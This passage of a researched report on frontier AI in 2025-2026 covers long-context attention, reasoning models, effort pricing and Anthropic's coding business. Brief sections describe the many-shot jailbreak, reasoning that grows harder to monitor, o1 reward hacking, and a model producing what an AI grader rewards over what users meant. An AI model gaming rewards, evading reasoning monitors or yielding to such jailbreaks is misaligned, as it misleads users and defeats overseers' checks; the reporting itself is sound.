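The saving made the model harder to run. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) explains that the software has to manage two kinds of memory, one of which overwrites itself. To return to an earlier point in a conversation, a server can drop the later entries from an ordinary cache, but it can recover overwritten memory only if it saved a copy.

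Because Moonshot published the method, others could use it quickly. AliceAI's developers compared it with a similar design from Alibaba in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters and found gains of about 2 to 6 percentage points in mathematics. They adopted it with the same ratio of about three linear-attention layers to one full-attention layer. They published their report in November 2026, four months after Kimi K3 and 13 months after Moonshot's original paper.

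### Advertised and usable length

A context window limits how much text a model accepts, but a model may accept a long text without using it well. The first popular test hid one sentence, the "needle", in a long, unrelated text and asked the model to retrieve it. Google reported in 2024 that Gemini 1.5 Pro found the needle 99% of the time in texts of up to a million tokens. But this task is easy because the needle stands out from its surroundings. The RULER benchmark, which Nvidia researchers published two months later, added tasks such as finding several facts, following a chain of references and counting frequent words. All the models first tested on it had advertised windows of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half performed adequately at that length.

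OpenAI's MRCR test makes retrieval harder in another way. It places several almost identical requests in a long conversation, such as repeated requests for a poem about the same animal, and asks the model to reproduce one particular answer, perhaps the second. CorpusQA asks questions about a whole collection of documents. DeepSeek considers it closer to real use, and ran three models on both tests with a million tokens of context:

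| Model | MRCR | CorpusQA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.9 | 71.7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 83.5 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.3 | 53.8 |

Google had offered a million-token window two years before DeepSeek, but Gemini came last on both tests. DeepSeek had an interest in the result and ran Gemini at its "high" setting but the other two models at "max", though Gemini trailed Claude by at least 16 points, which is probably too much for that to explain. DeepSeek left out GPT-5.4 because OpenAI's interface failed to answer many of the very long requests. This suggests that a lack of serving capacity can also make a window shorter in practice than advertised.

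Even with the best of these CorpusQA scores, more than a quarter of the answers were wrong. On MRCR, V4's accuracy was steady up to 128,000 tokens and declined visibly after that, so its reliable context length was closer to an eighth of the advertised length.

How well a model uses its context window also depends on how much it reasons. Without written reasoning, V4-Pro scored 44.7 on MRCR and 35.6 on CorpusQA, about half of its best results. A customer who turns reasoning off to save money may pay for a million tokens of input that the model uses poorly.

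Artificial Analysis tests models on shorter but realistic material, with 100 questions that each require combining information from several documents totaling about 100,000 tokens. The scores on Kimi K3's model card, from July 2026, are close: 74.7 for Kimi K3, 74.3 for GPT-5.5, 73.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 71.3 for GLM-5.2, 70.0 for Claude Fable 5 and 67.7 for Claude Opus 4.8. With 100 questions, the top three are effectively tied. Fable 5 was among the strongest models overall that month, so a model can be strong in general without leading on long documents.

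It is harder to tell whether the new attention designs work as intended. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) examines a known fault in which models direct much of their attention to the first token, regardless of its content. In one experiment, adding a gate to the attention layer cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%, but the test stopped at 128,000 tokens. Kimi K3 has such a gate and accepts a million tokens, but Moonshot published only benchmark scores at that length. Those scores may be enough for buyers whose documents resemble the benchmark, but measurements of how the model distributes its attention would help other buyers predict where it will fail.

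Long context windows also created a safety problem. In April 2024 Anthropic described an attack that fills a prompt with up to 256 invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, followed by a real harmful question. A handful of exchanges had little effect, but models answered the harmful question more often as the number rose. The attack had been impractical when windows held only a few thousand tokens.

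### Search and notes as alternatives

The older way to work with a large collection, called retrieval-augmented generation, is to search it first and give the model only the matching passages. This is far cheaper. At Gemini 4 Carbon's price of $4 per million input tokens, a million-token prompt costs $4, while one with 10,000 relevant tokens costs 4 cents. If the server has kept the cache from an earlier question, reading the million tokens again costs 20 cents, still five times as much as the shorter prompt.

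Search fails when the first query misses something important. A model can reduce this risk by running the search itself, reading the results and trying again. DeepSeek found that this method consistently beat a single round of retrieval in its chatbot, especially on complex questions, and cost only slightly more. Loading the whole collection into the context window still makes sense when the answer depends on small details throughout it and no short list of passages is enough. CorpusQA tests that kind of question, and the scores above show that models are still far from handling it reliably.

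Agents that work for hours fill the context window with their own steps. One remedy is compaction, in which the agent replaces its older history with a summary. Moonshot tested Kimi K3 on BrowseComp, a set of hard web research questions. The model scored 91.2 with compaction at 300,000 tokens and 90.4 with the full million tokens and no compaction. The difference is too small to favour either method, so the other 700,000 tokens brought no measurable benefit on this task.

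Summaries lose detail, however, which may harm web research less than other work. DeepSeek's previous model discarded its earlier reasoning whenever the user sent a new message, and then had to work out the state of the problem again. V4 keeps all its reasoning during tasks that use tools. Long context windows may be more valuable as working memory for agents than for holding long texts.

### From surcharges to flat rates

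Google used to charge more for long prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens, and $4 and $18 for longer ones. Google's price list shows the same threshold and proportional increases for an earlier model. Gemini 4 Argon has one rate for prompts of any length, according to Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026). Kimi K3 also has a flat rate, $3 for input and $15 for output, according to the reseller APIYI.

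The software vendor Morph attributes Kimi's flat price to its architecture. That is plausible, since about three quarters of the layers use no more computation per token at the end of the window than at the start. But a developer whose costs rise with prompt length can also charge a flat price, by setting an average at which customers with short prompts subsidize those with long ones.

Google's change did not make long prompts cheaper for long. Here is the cost of two jobs that each produce 5,000 tokens of output:

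| Input | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Argon until 30 November 2026 | Argon from 1 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | $0.26 | $0.25 | $0.50 |
| 500,000 tokens | $2.09 | $1.05 | $2.10 |

Argon's introductory rates of $2 and $10 ended on 30 November, and the standard rates are $4 and $20, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements. The flat rate is therefore close to the old surcharged rate for long prompts, and now applies to all prompts. Customers get a stronger model than Gemini 3.1 Pro for the money, but the price of short prompts has doubled.

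Google is also bringing back a charge for memory, this time as a fee for caching prompts. From 12 January 2027, saving a prompt in the cache will cost 1.25 times the normal input price on the newer Gemini 4 models, and keeping it there longer will cost more, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

### What Google's advantage rests on now

A million-token context window no longer sets Gemini apart, and Google has not tried to regain the lead with a larger one. Research in 2024 reached 10 million tokens, but all four Gemini 4 models have a limit of 1,048,576. That limit now covers both input and output, including the model's reasoning, so a single answer can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. This suits long pieces of work, but anyone monitoring the model's reasoning has much more to read.

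Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and announced the eighth generation in April 2026 (Blockchain News, 2026). Designing its own chips saves Google the profit margin that others pay to Nvidia and lets its engineers plan chips and models together. This should help most where memory is the bottleneck, as it is with long contexts, though Google doesn't publish the serving costs that would show how large the saving is. Google also rents TPUs to Anthropic, so the advantage is not exclusive to Google.

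Google's distribution is harder to copy. Google can put Gemini into Search and its other products, whose users don't have to choose a new service. Its cloud business also sells rivals' models, including Meta's Muse, SpaceX's Grok, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Claude Fable 5.2, which it offered on the day of its release. Google can therefore earn money from customers who prefer those models. Economists call these products and services complementary assets, which a firm sells alongside an invention and can still profit from after others copy it. These assets explain how Google could fall to seventh place in early September 2026 without an obvious crisis, whereas OpenAI had declared one over a threat to ChatGPT.

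Google then released models quickly. Argon had appeared in Artificial Analysis' rankings by the end of September, and the other three models followed within 36 days of its general release:

| Model | General release | Standard price, input and output | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | $4 and $20 | Long, complex tasks |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | $4 and $20 | The hardest reasoning and coding |
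| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 12 November | $1.50 and $7.50 | Everyday coding and agents |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November | $3 and $15 | Demanding work at higher speed |

On 15 December, nine weeks after Argon's general release, Google will redirect all requests for it to Carbon. The price per token is the same, but Google warns that Carbon may write more reasoning on complex tasks, which would raise the cost per task.

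The releases followed a difficult summer for Google. Gemini 3.5 Pro, the model reported as delayed in July, had missed its June launch while Google tested it with partners, according to 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026). On 21 July Google released three smaller models instead and disclosed that it was pretraining Gemini 4. Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* (2026) said Google had looked almost quiet compared with Anthropic and OpenAI. Google Cloud's mid-November list of supported models includes Gemini 3.1 Pro but not 3.5 Pro, so Google may have skipped 3.5 Pro. Google also lost both of Gemini's co-leads, Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, on the day it named the executive in charge of Gemini 4, according to The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4*.

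The forecasting firm FutureSearch expected the flagship Gemini 4 in June 2027 and gave only a 10% chance of a release before mid-March. Argon came out five months before even the March date. FutureSearch assumed that pretraining started on 21 July, but Google had said only that the run was under way, so it may have begun much earlier.

If Argon came from that run, Google had at most 84 days between the announcement and general release to finish pretraining, complete the later stages of training and test the model. If the run produced Carbon instead, Google had up to 112 days. Either way, Google had less time to test the finished model than the six months OpenAI's testers had for GPT-4, and it was trying to recover from seventh place at the time.

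## OpenAI's o1 and models that reason for longer

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024. The model wrote a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, and OpenAI had trained it to make those steps useful. Rivals took only about four months to release their own reasoning models, but o1 changed how every frontier lab trains its models. Google's lead in context length lasted longer, at 14 months, but Google gained little from it.

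### How a model learns to reason

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token of existing text. For o1, OpenAI added large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. OpenAI has not published its algorithm, but a simple version for a mathematics problem with a known answer works like this:

1. The model writes several attempts, each with its own reasoning and final answer.
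2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and awards 1 or 0.
3. The training software subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

Suppose two of eight attempts at a problem are right. The average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every attempt counts for zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so the problems have to be neither too easy nor too hard for the model at that stage.

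OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the first one failed. The model can learn these habits without being shown them, because attempts that use them reach the right answer more often and training therefore makes them more common. *o1 a technical primer*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, calls this kind of reasoning implicit search because the model explores and rejects approaches within its own text, without a separate search program directing it.

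The method works best when a program can easily check the answer. Sums and software are much easier to check this way than essays, which largely explains why the gains have been uneven.

Longer reasoning helps because a model does a limited amount of computation for each token. Generating more tokens lets it do more computation on a problem and build on results it has already written down. OpenAI's graphs show o1's accuracy in mathematics rising smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each problem. But the graphs use a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step multiplies the amount of compute, so every further gain of the same size takes more additional compute than the last.

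### What o1 could do in 2024

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (a mathematics exam for strong school students) | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| Codeforces (programming contests), percentile among human competitors | 11th | 62nd | 89th |
| GPQA Diamond (expert-level science), physics | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, biology | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% |
| MMLU (questions from 57 subjects) | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

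GPT-4o was OpenAI's main model without this training. The gains over it were largest where an answer depends on a chain of steps. Scores rose by 33 points in physics, but by fewer than 8 in biology and 3 on MMLU, where GPT-4o already did well. People comparing anonymous answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o strongly preferred o1-preview for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks.

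OpenAI released the full o1 in ChatGPT on 5 December 2024. About eight months later, it released GPT-5 mini, which was cheaper than o1 and scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

### How much of the later progress came from reasoning?

Epoch AI fitted one trend line to the ten non-reasoning models that led their class on release, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to the thirteen leading reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. The non-reasoning line rises by about 6 ECI points a year and the reasoning line by about 14. The reasoning line also starts almost 5 points higher in September 2024, equal to about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate. If the non-reasoning trend had continued, the best model of June 2026 would have scored about 144. Claude Fable 5 scored 162, on the scale Epoch used before its November revision.

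Progress clearly sped up, but it is harder to say how much of the acceleration came from reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points out that, within a few months, labs used more reinforcement learning, had models write reasoning tokens and spent more compute on each answer. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the acceleration in April 2024, five months before o1-preview. That analysis fitted too few models to date the change to the month, but some of the acceleration may have started before reasoning models reached the public.

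There is also no comparison group of non-reasoning models after February 2025, because Epoch counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. The index does not hold computation per question constant either. Epoch scored o1 at high effort and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning, so part of the rise comes from using more computation.

The acceleration may also be narrower than the ECI suggests. Epoch found it in three of four measures, all weighted towards mathematics and programming. The exception was WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Progress there continued at its old pace, but Epoch had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

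Comparing two Alibaba models gives a cleaner estimate of the effect of reasoning. Epoch's table lists two versions of Qwen3-235B with the same date in July 2025, one for reasoning and one for direct answers. The reasoning version scored 144.8 and the other 139.0. This gap of nearly 6 points is close to the initial jump between Epoch's two lines, so reasoning probably explains most of that jump. It probably also explains much of the faster growth since then, but one pair of models isn't enough to establish how much.

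### How quickly rivals followed

| Developer | First reasoning model in Epoch's data | Days after o1-preview | First model to score above o1 | Days after o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1, 20 January 2025 | 130 | V3.2-Exp, 29 September 2025 | 298 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 21 January 2025 | 131 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 31 March 2025 | 116 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025 | 165 | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 168 |
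| xAI | Grok 3, 9 April 2025 | 209 | Grok 4, 9 July 2025 | 216 |

The rivals' dates are for the versions Epoch tested, and the last column measures the lag from o1's release in ChatGPT. Some developers had shown previews earlier, so their real lags were shorter. The date for xAI is the least certain, because Epoch would have counted Grok 3 as a reasoning model regardless of its design.

DeepSeek was the first of the four developers to follow OpenAI with a reasoning model, but the other three scored above the full o1 before it did. Its updated R1 came within a point of o1 in May 2025, a gap well inside the margin of error. R1's low price and downloadable weights made it matter more than its score alone would have.

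OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning from users and showed them a summary instead, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Rivals could otherwise have trained their own models on the reasoning, a technique called distillation. Hiding it did not delay rivals for long. Every competitor knew from the announcement that the approach worked, and a lab could apply it to a base model it already had, without the changes to attention and memory that a million-token window required.

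### The price of a deeper answer

GPT-6 Astra has five effort settings, with medium as the default. Artificial Analysis measured all five on its Intelligence Index, and three of them are enough to show the trade-off:

| Effort | Score | Output tokens, all tests | Time per task | Wait before the answer starts | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 minutes | 3 seconds | $1.42 |
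| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 minutes | 6 seconds | about $2.30 (estimate) |
| Maximum | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 minutes | 200 seconds | $6.24 |

The cost at low effort comes from a Korean edition of the Artificial Analysis page. The cost at medium effort is an estimate that assumes cost rises in proportion to output tokens between the low and maximum settings.

Going from low to medium effort adds nine points for about 90 cents, or 10 cents a point, while going from medium to maximum adds five points for nearly $4, or about 80 cents a point. A customer with a routine job would waste money at maximum effort, but a drug company or a bank might pay $4 more for a better answer to an important question.

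Labs also compete to reach the same level of capability with fewer tokens. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 in September using about 27,000 output tokens per task, compared with 78,000 for Claude Fable 5.1.

The price premium for deeper capability doesn't last long. According to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026), GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, also scores 57 at maximum effort but costs $1.01 per task. This is a sixth of GPT-6 Astra's cost.

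### One developer, a fast product and a deep one

Before effort settings, a lab needed separate models to sell both quick answers and deep ones. Now it can train one model and let the customer choose the effort setting. With automatic routing, a small model selects the effort setting, or a different model, based on each request.

The saving can be large. If a router sent nine tenths of a set of tasks to GPT-6 Astra at low effort and the rest at maximum, the average cost would be

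0.9 × $1.42 + 0.1 × $6.24 = $1.90

That is 70% less than running everything at maximum. But the router may misclassify a hard question as easy, and the user then gets a weaker answer and may never find out that a better one was available.

OpenAI has a strong reason to keep most answers cheap. In April 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, and about 95% of them paid nothing, according to WTOP News' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI shifts its focus to business users amid Anthropic pressure* (2026). At that scale, even a few cents of extra reasoning per request would add up quickly. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* says the company also saves its best chips for training frontier models and serves high-volume work on cheaper ones.

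A developer's quick everyday model can be far weaker than its model that reasons for longer. GPT-5.5 scores 158.7 in Epoch's table, while GPT-5.5 Instant, a quick model released twelve days later, scores 143.6, about level with o1 from December 2024. Someone who judges AI by its instant answers may therefore be seeing what the best models could do more than a year earlier.

OpenAI also still sells separate models, with Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work. For some jobs, the two differ little. OpenAI found that Sol scored within half a point of Astra on one coding test at about a fifth of the cost, and many of its employees use Sol by default.

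### Many attempts and long runs

Customers can also buy depth by having a model try a problem many times in parallel. If each attempt has a probability p of success, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success and fifty give 99.5%. The difficulty is recognising which attempt is right.

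On the AIME math exam, OpenAI's o1 scored 74% with a single attempt at each problem. It scored 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a trained scoring model chose among 1,000. Taking the most common answer raised GPT-4o's score only from 9% to 13%, because its most common answer to these problems was usually wrong.

In programming, developers can use tests to choose among a model's candidate solutions. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on code and had it attempt the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. With 50 submissions per problem, selected partly by running tests, it scored 213 points and ranked around the middle of the human contestants. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal.

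Parallel attempts cost more but add little waiting time. Long agent runs add both cost and time, but they give the model information it couldn't get by reasoning alone. An agent writes code, runs it, reads the error and tries again, for hours if necessary. By volume, this is now the main way businesses use OpenAI's models. In June 2026, the coding agent Codex produced 64% of the output tokens that enterprise customers received from Codex and ChatGPT together, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*.

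OpenAI's Pro models, which use extra compute on each answer, give a rough idea of how much that compute helps a lab compete. On Epoch's scale, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3 points higher than GPT-5.5, equal to about eleven weeks of progress at the recent rate. GPT-5 Pro scored only 0.3 points higher than GPT-5, or about a week of progress. Both gaps are within the uncertainty of the scores. Extra compute can put a lab in first place, but a rival's next release can easily erase a lead of that size.

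### What depth buys now

Mathematics suits reasoning models especially well because its arguments take many steps and the answers can often be checked. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's rankings both in mathematics and overall.

The model has also improved at unfamiliar problems. ARC-AGI-3 measures how many actions a model needs to solve new environments. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. In OpenAI's launch announcement, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation called this effectively human parity on the benchmark. GPT-6.2 Astra then scored 9 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on scientific work at the command line, at less than a third of the cost.

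Extra reasoning helps much less when the model lacks a fact. A model can combine things it knows, but it can't work out the date of an obscure event that its training data never covered. It has to look the date up or say that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate measures how often a model guesses instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't answer correctly. GPT-6 Astra's rate at maximum effort was 51%, a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 92%.

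Models that reason for longer can also misunderstand what the user wants. Mowshowitz found that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user asked for. He also complained that it was good at producing what an AI grader would reward, which might not be what the user intended. This is one reviewer's judgement, supported by mostly negative reactions he collected from other users. But it fits the training method, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes the check, and a user's unstated wishes are hard to check for.

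### Reasoning and safety

Reasoning made some safeguards stronger at first. On OpenAI's harder tests, which included attempts to trick the model into harmful answers, o1-preview responded safely 93% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. OpenAI partly credited the improvement to teaching the model the company's safety rules and how to reason about them.

OpenAI also hoped to monitor the model's reasoning for signs of manipulation. It argued that this would work only if it did not train the model to make its reasoning look acceptable, because the reasoning might then no longer reveal manipulation. This was a good argument, though slightly at odds with training the model to reason about safety rules. OpenAI's commercial interest in keeping the raw reasoning secret also prevented outsiders from monitoring it. In OpenAI's own tests two years later, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor.

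OpenAI observed reward hacking in o1 as well, in which the model found ways to earn reward without doing the task as intended. More reinforcement learning gives a model more practice at solving problems, but also more chances to learn such shortcuts.

Effort settings also complicate safety testing. The o1 programming model performed at a mediocre level with 50 submissions and at gold-medal level with 10,000, using the same parameters. A lab that uses little compute to test a model for dangerous abilities could miss what a determined attacker would get by using more.

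### How many customers want depth?

*The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that weekly requests to OpenAI's frontier reasoning models grew 3.5-fold per active business user between 20 April and 22 November 2026. Total requests per user grew 1.4-fold, so the frontier models' share of requests grew 2.5-fold.

The meaning of that increase depends on the starting share, which OpenAI's summary does not give. It can't have been more than 40%, or the final share would exceed 100%. If it was 10%, requests to other models also grew, by about 17% per user, and businesses mostly added deep reasoning to what they were already doing. If it was 30%, requests to other models halved, and businesses mostly switched to it. The first case would be better for revenue from new uses, while the second would put more pressure on computing capacity for each request.

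According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), the sample covers ChatGPT's Business and Enterprise plans. It leaves out free users, who make up most of ChatGPT's audience. It also counts requests, and workers whose employers have already paid for a subscription may choose the strongest model just because it is available. OpenAI has an obvious interest in finding demand for its most expensive products. Even so, a 2.5-fold rise in share over seven months is too large to dismiss as a quirk of the sample.

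Demand for frontier models extends beyond a few specialists. The average user in a research department sent only 1.18 times as large a share of their messages to frontier models as the average business user did. Departments whose tasks gained more from GPT-5.6 also tended to increase their use of frontier models faster, but the correlation was just 0.34 across 19 departments. Differences in benchmark gains account for about 12% of the variation in growth, and with so few departments, a correlation at least that strong would appear by chance about 15% of the time. This is weak evidence that better scores attract use.

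Earlier growth figures were even larger. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reported that the average organisation's use of reasoning tokens through the API had grown 320-fold in a year, but the base was tiny because reasoning models were new at the start of that year. By the end of the year, 14% of monthly active enterprise users had still never used reasoning, according to Tech Edition's *Enterprise AI adoption accelerates as organisations deepen workflow integration*.

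Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* reports that as AI bills rose in 2026, businesses realised that most tasks didn't always require the most advanced models, and some moved work to cheap Chinese ones. One founder said his video game company often did need the most advanced models, and he was queuing for an Anthropic event partly to ask how to make them cheaper.

These accounts are compatible. A company can send its routine work to a cheap model and still make more requests to the best one, particularly as agents take on jobs that used to be too hard to delegate. The customers who need depth may be a minority, but each of their tasks can use many times the tokens of an ordinary question. They are valuable to a lab that has enough chips to serve them, but they make an existing shortage worse.

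## Anthropic's concentration on software engineering

Programmers are among the customers who pay most for difficult work that uses many tokens, and Anthropic has built its business around them. Its revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, and reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Most of that growth came from businesses. OpenAI has a much larger audience, but most of its users pay nothing.

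### From one use among many to the main product

According to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*, Anthropic listed coding as one use of Claude at its launch in March 2023, alongside writing, summarising and answering questions. Anthropic doesn't publish how much code its training data contains, but its emphasis on programming was clear by the time it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) credits those two models with winning business customers from OpenAI. By late 2025 Anthropic had 32% of business use and 42% in coding, while OpenAI's share of business use had fallen to 25% from 50% in 2023.

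Claude Code lets the model edit and test code directly in a programmer's files, one step after another. Anthropic first previewed it in February 2025 and made it generally available in May. The idea was easy to copy, and OpenAI released a similar tool, Codex CLI, in April.

This way of working suits a company that charges by use, because at each step the model reads the whole record of the job so far. If a job takes 40 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads

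2,000 + 4,000 + … + 80,000 = 1,640,000 tokens

That comes to $13.12 at Claude Fable 5.2's input price of $8 per million tokens, which is lower than its predecessor's. If text the server has already stored costs a tenth of the normal price, the bill falls to $1.89, still more than 100 times the cost of reading one 2,000-token question. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from usage, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*.

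### Revenue and the cost of compute

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.33 billion | about 200% | $2.14 billion |
| Second half of 2025 | $3.43 billion | $5.00 billion | 146% | $5.92 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $8.95 billion | 55% | $0.69 billion |

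Anthropic disclosed these results in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. The revenue and losses come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, and the compute total for 2025 comes from The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). The middle row is the full year of 2025 minus the first half.

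Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its compute spending grew less than fourfold. The company partly credits better use of its computing power, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. The company made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter. Its net loss for the half-year was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge. Anthropic has borrowed money that lenders can convert into shares, and the charge records the rise in those shares' value.

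Third-quarter revenue reached $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, while compute cost nearly $10 billion. Compute's share of revenue was just under 60%, slightly higher than in the first half. Quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 140% to 45%. At 45% a quarter, revenue would grow about 4.4-fold in a year. Earlier in 2026, Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold.

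That difference matters because Anthropic orders chips years ahead. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned early in 2026 that a company could go bankrupt if it planned for tenfold growth and got fivefold, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. One slow quarter leaves Anthropic far from bankruptcy. It held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and it was profitable in the third quarter on its own adjusted measure.

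Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to models that users disliked (Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5), concerns over how long Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data, and the strength of GPT-6 Astra. If that is right, business customers are less loyal than investors might hope. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that a benchmark lead fades within a year or so but the cost of switching suppliers does not. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports net revenue retention of about 900% in September, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending nine times as much. That supports PitchBook's argument, but customers who pay by use can cut their spending without cancelling anything, and Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

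Anthropic also depends on companies that compete with it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all build or sell rival models, rent it computing power and sell Claude through their cloud services. Those sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year. PitchBook also considers the specialisation a risk, because a plateau in business coding would hit Anthropic before it had built up other sources of income.

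### How much compute Anthropic has promised to buy

Press reports of Anthropic's compute commitments range from $417 billion to about $800 billion because they count different things:

- $417 billion is the minimum that Anthropic must pay in future, mostly for leases on equipment and data centres and for cloud services, according to Outlook Business' *Claude Maker Anthropic Files For IPO, Reveals $417 Bn Commitments*.
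- About $450 billion is The Wall Street Journal's count of noncancelable cloud agreements in a draft of the prospectus, which Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* relays.
- $518 billion is the total over ten years in an earlier Reuters report. Anthropic cannot cancel about 80% of it, or must pay whether or not it uses the capacity, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*.
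- $600 billion or more covers all existing commitments. Kahawatungu added up the named contracts and got about $637 billion, with some of them at their maximum value.
- $750 billion to $800 billion adds deals worth up to $150 billion that Anthropic was still negotiating.

The binding 80 per cent of the $518 billion is $414 billion, so it probably covers nearly the same obligations as the $417 billion. The Korea Times reports that the $518 billion is due in the coming year, which can't be right for a company that had just spent $9 billion on compute in six months.

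The firm commitment of $417 billion is about six times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. The agreements run from one to 20 years, so the yearly payments should be manageable if sales keep growing. But Anthropic must pay its suppliers even if its customers leave, which makes any long break from releasing better models expensive. A lab with smaller fixed payments could slow down for safety reasons at less risk to itself.

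### Does the specialisation show in the models?

Epoch AI calculates separate versions of its capability index for mathematics and software engineering. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. Fable's three-point lead equals about eleven weeks of progress at the recent rate, though each score is uncertain by a few points.

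OpenAI's launch announcement nonetheless called Astra the best model for software engineering to date. Astra did lead on Terminal-Bench v4.0, a test of command-line work, according to Artificial Analysis. On an index of coding agents, the software company Vellum points out, OpenAI's own table listed scores of 68.1 for Fable 5, 67.2 for Fable 5.1 and 67.0 for Astra, which is effectively a tie. Astra had a much clearer lead in mathematics. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, while Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% and so missed about five times as many problems.

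The evidence on coding for the models that followed in the autumn consists mostly of users' preferences. In late October Mowshowitz thought Claude Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available, and an early tester of GPT-6.2 still recommended Opus 5.5 for programming. These judgements suggest that Anthropic kept an edge with programmers, but they are weaker evidence than a measured gap in performance.

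Anthropic's models are broadly capable, although the company specialises in certain customers and emphasises certain skills. Its best model topped a general index, partly because such indices include many programming tests. Writing software also requires a model to read instructions, plan, search and correct itself, and those skills carry over to other office work.

### Why coding is an unusual niche

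Coding is well suited to reinforcement learning because automatic tests can check the model's work. A lab that specialised in legal advice would also find customers who pay well, but it would need lawyers to judge much of the model's work. Tests miss some things, such as whether the next programmer can understand the code.

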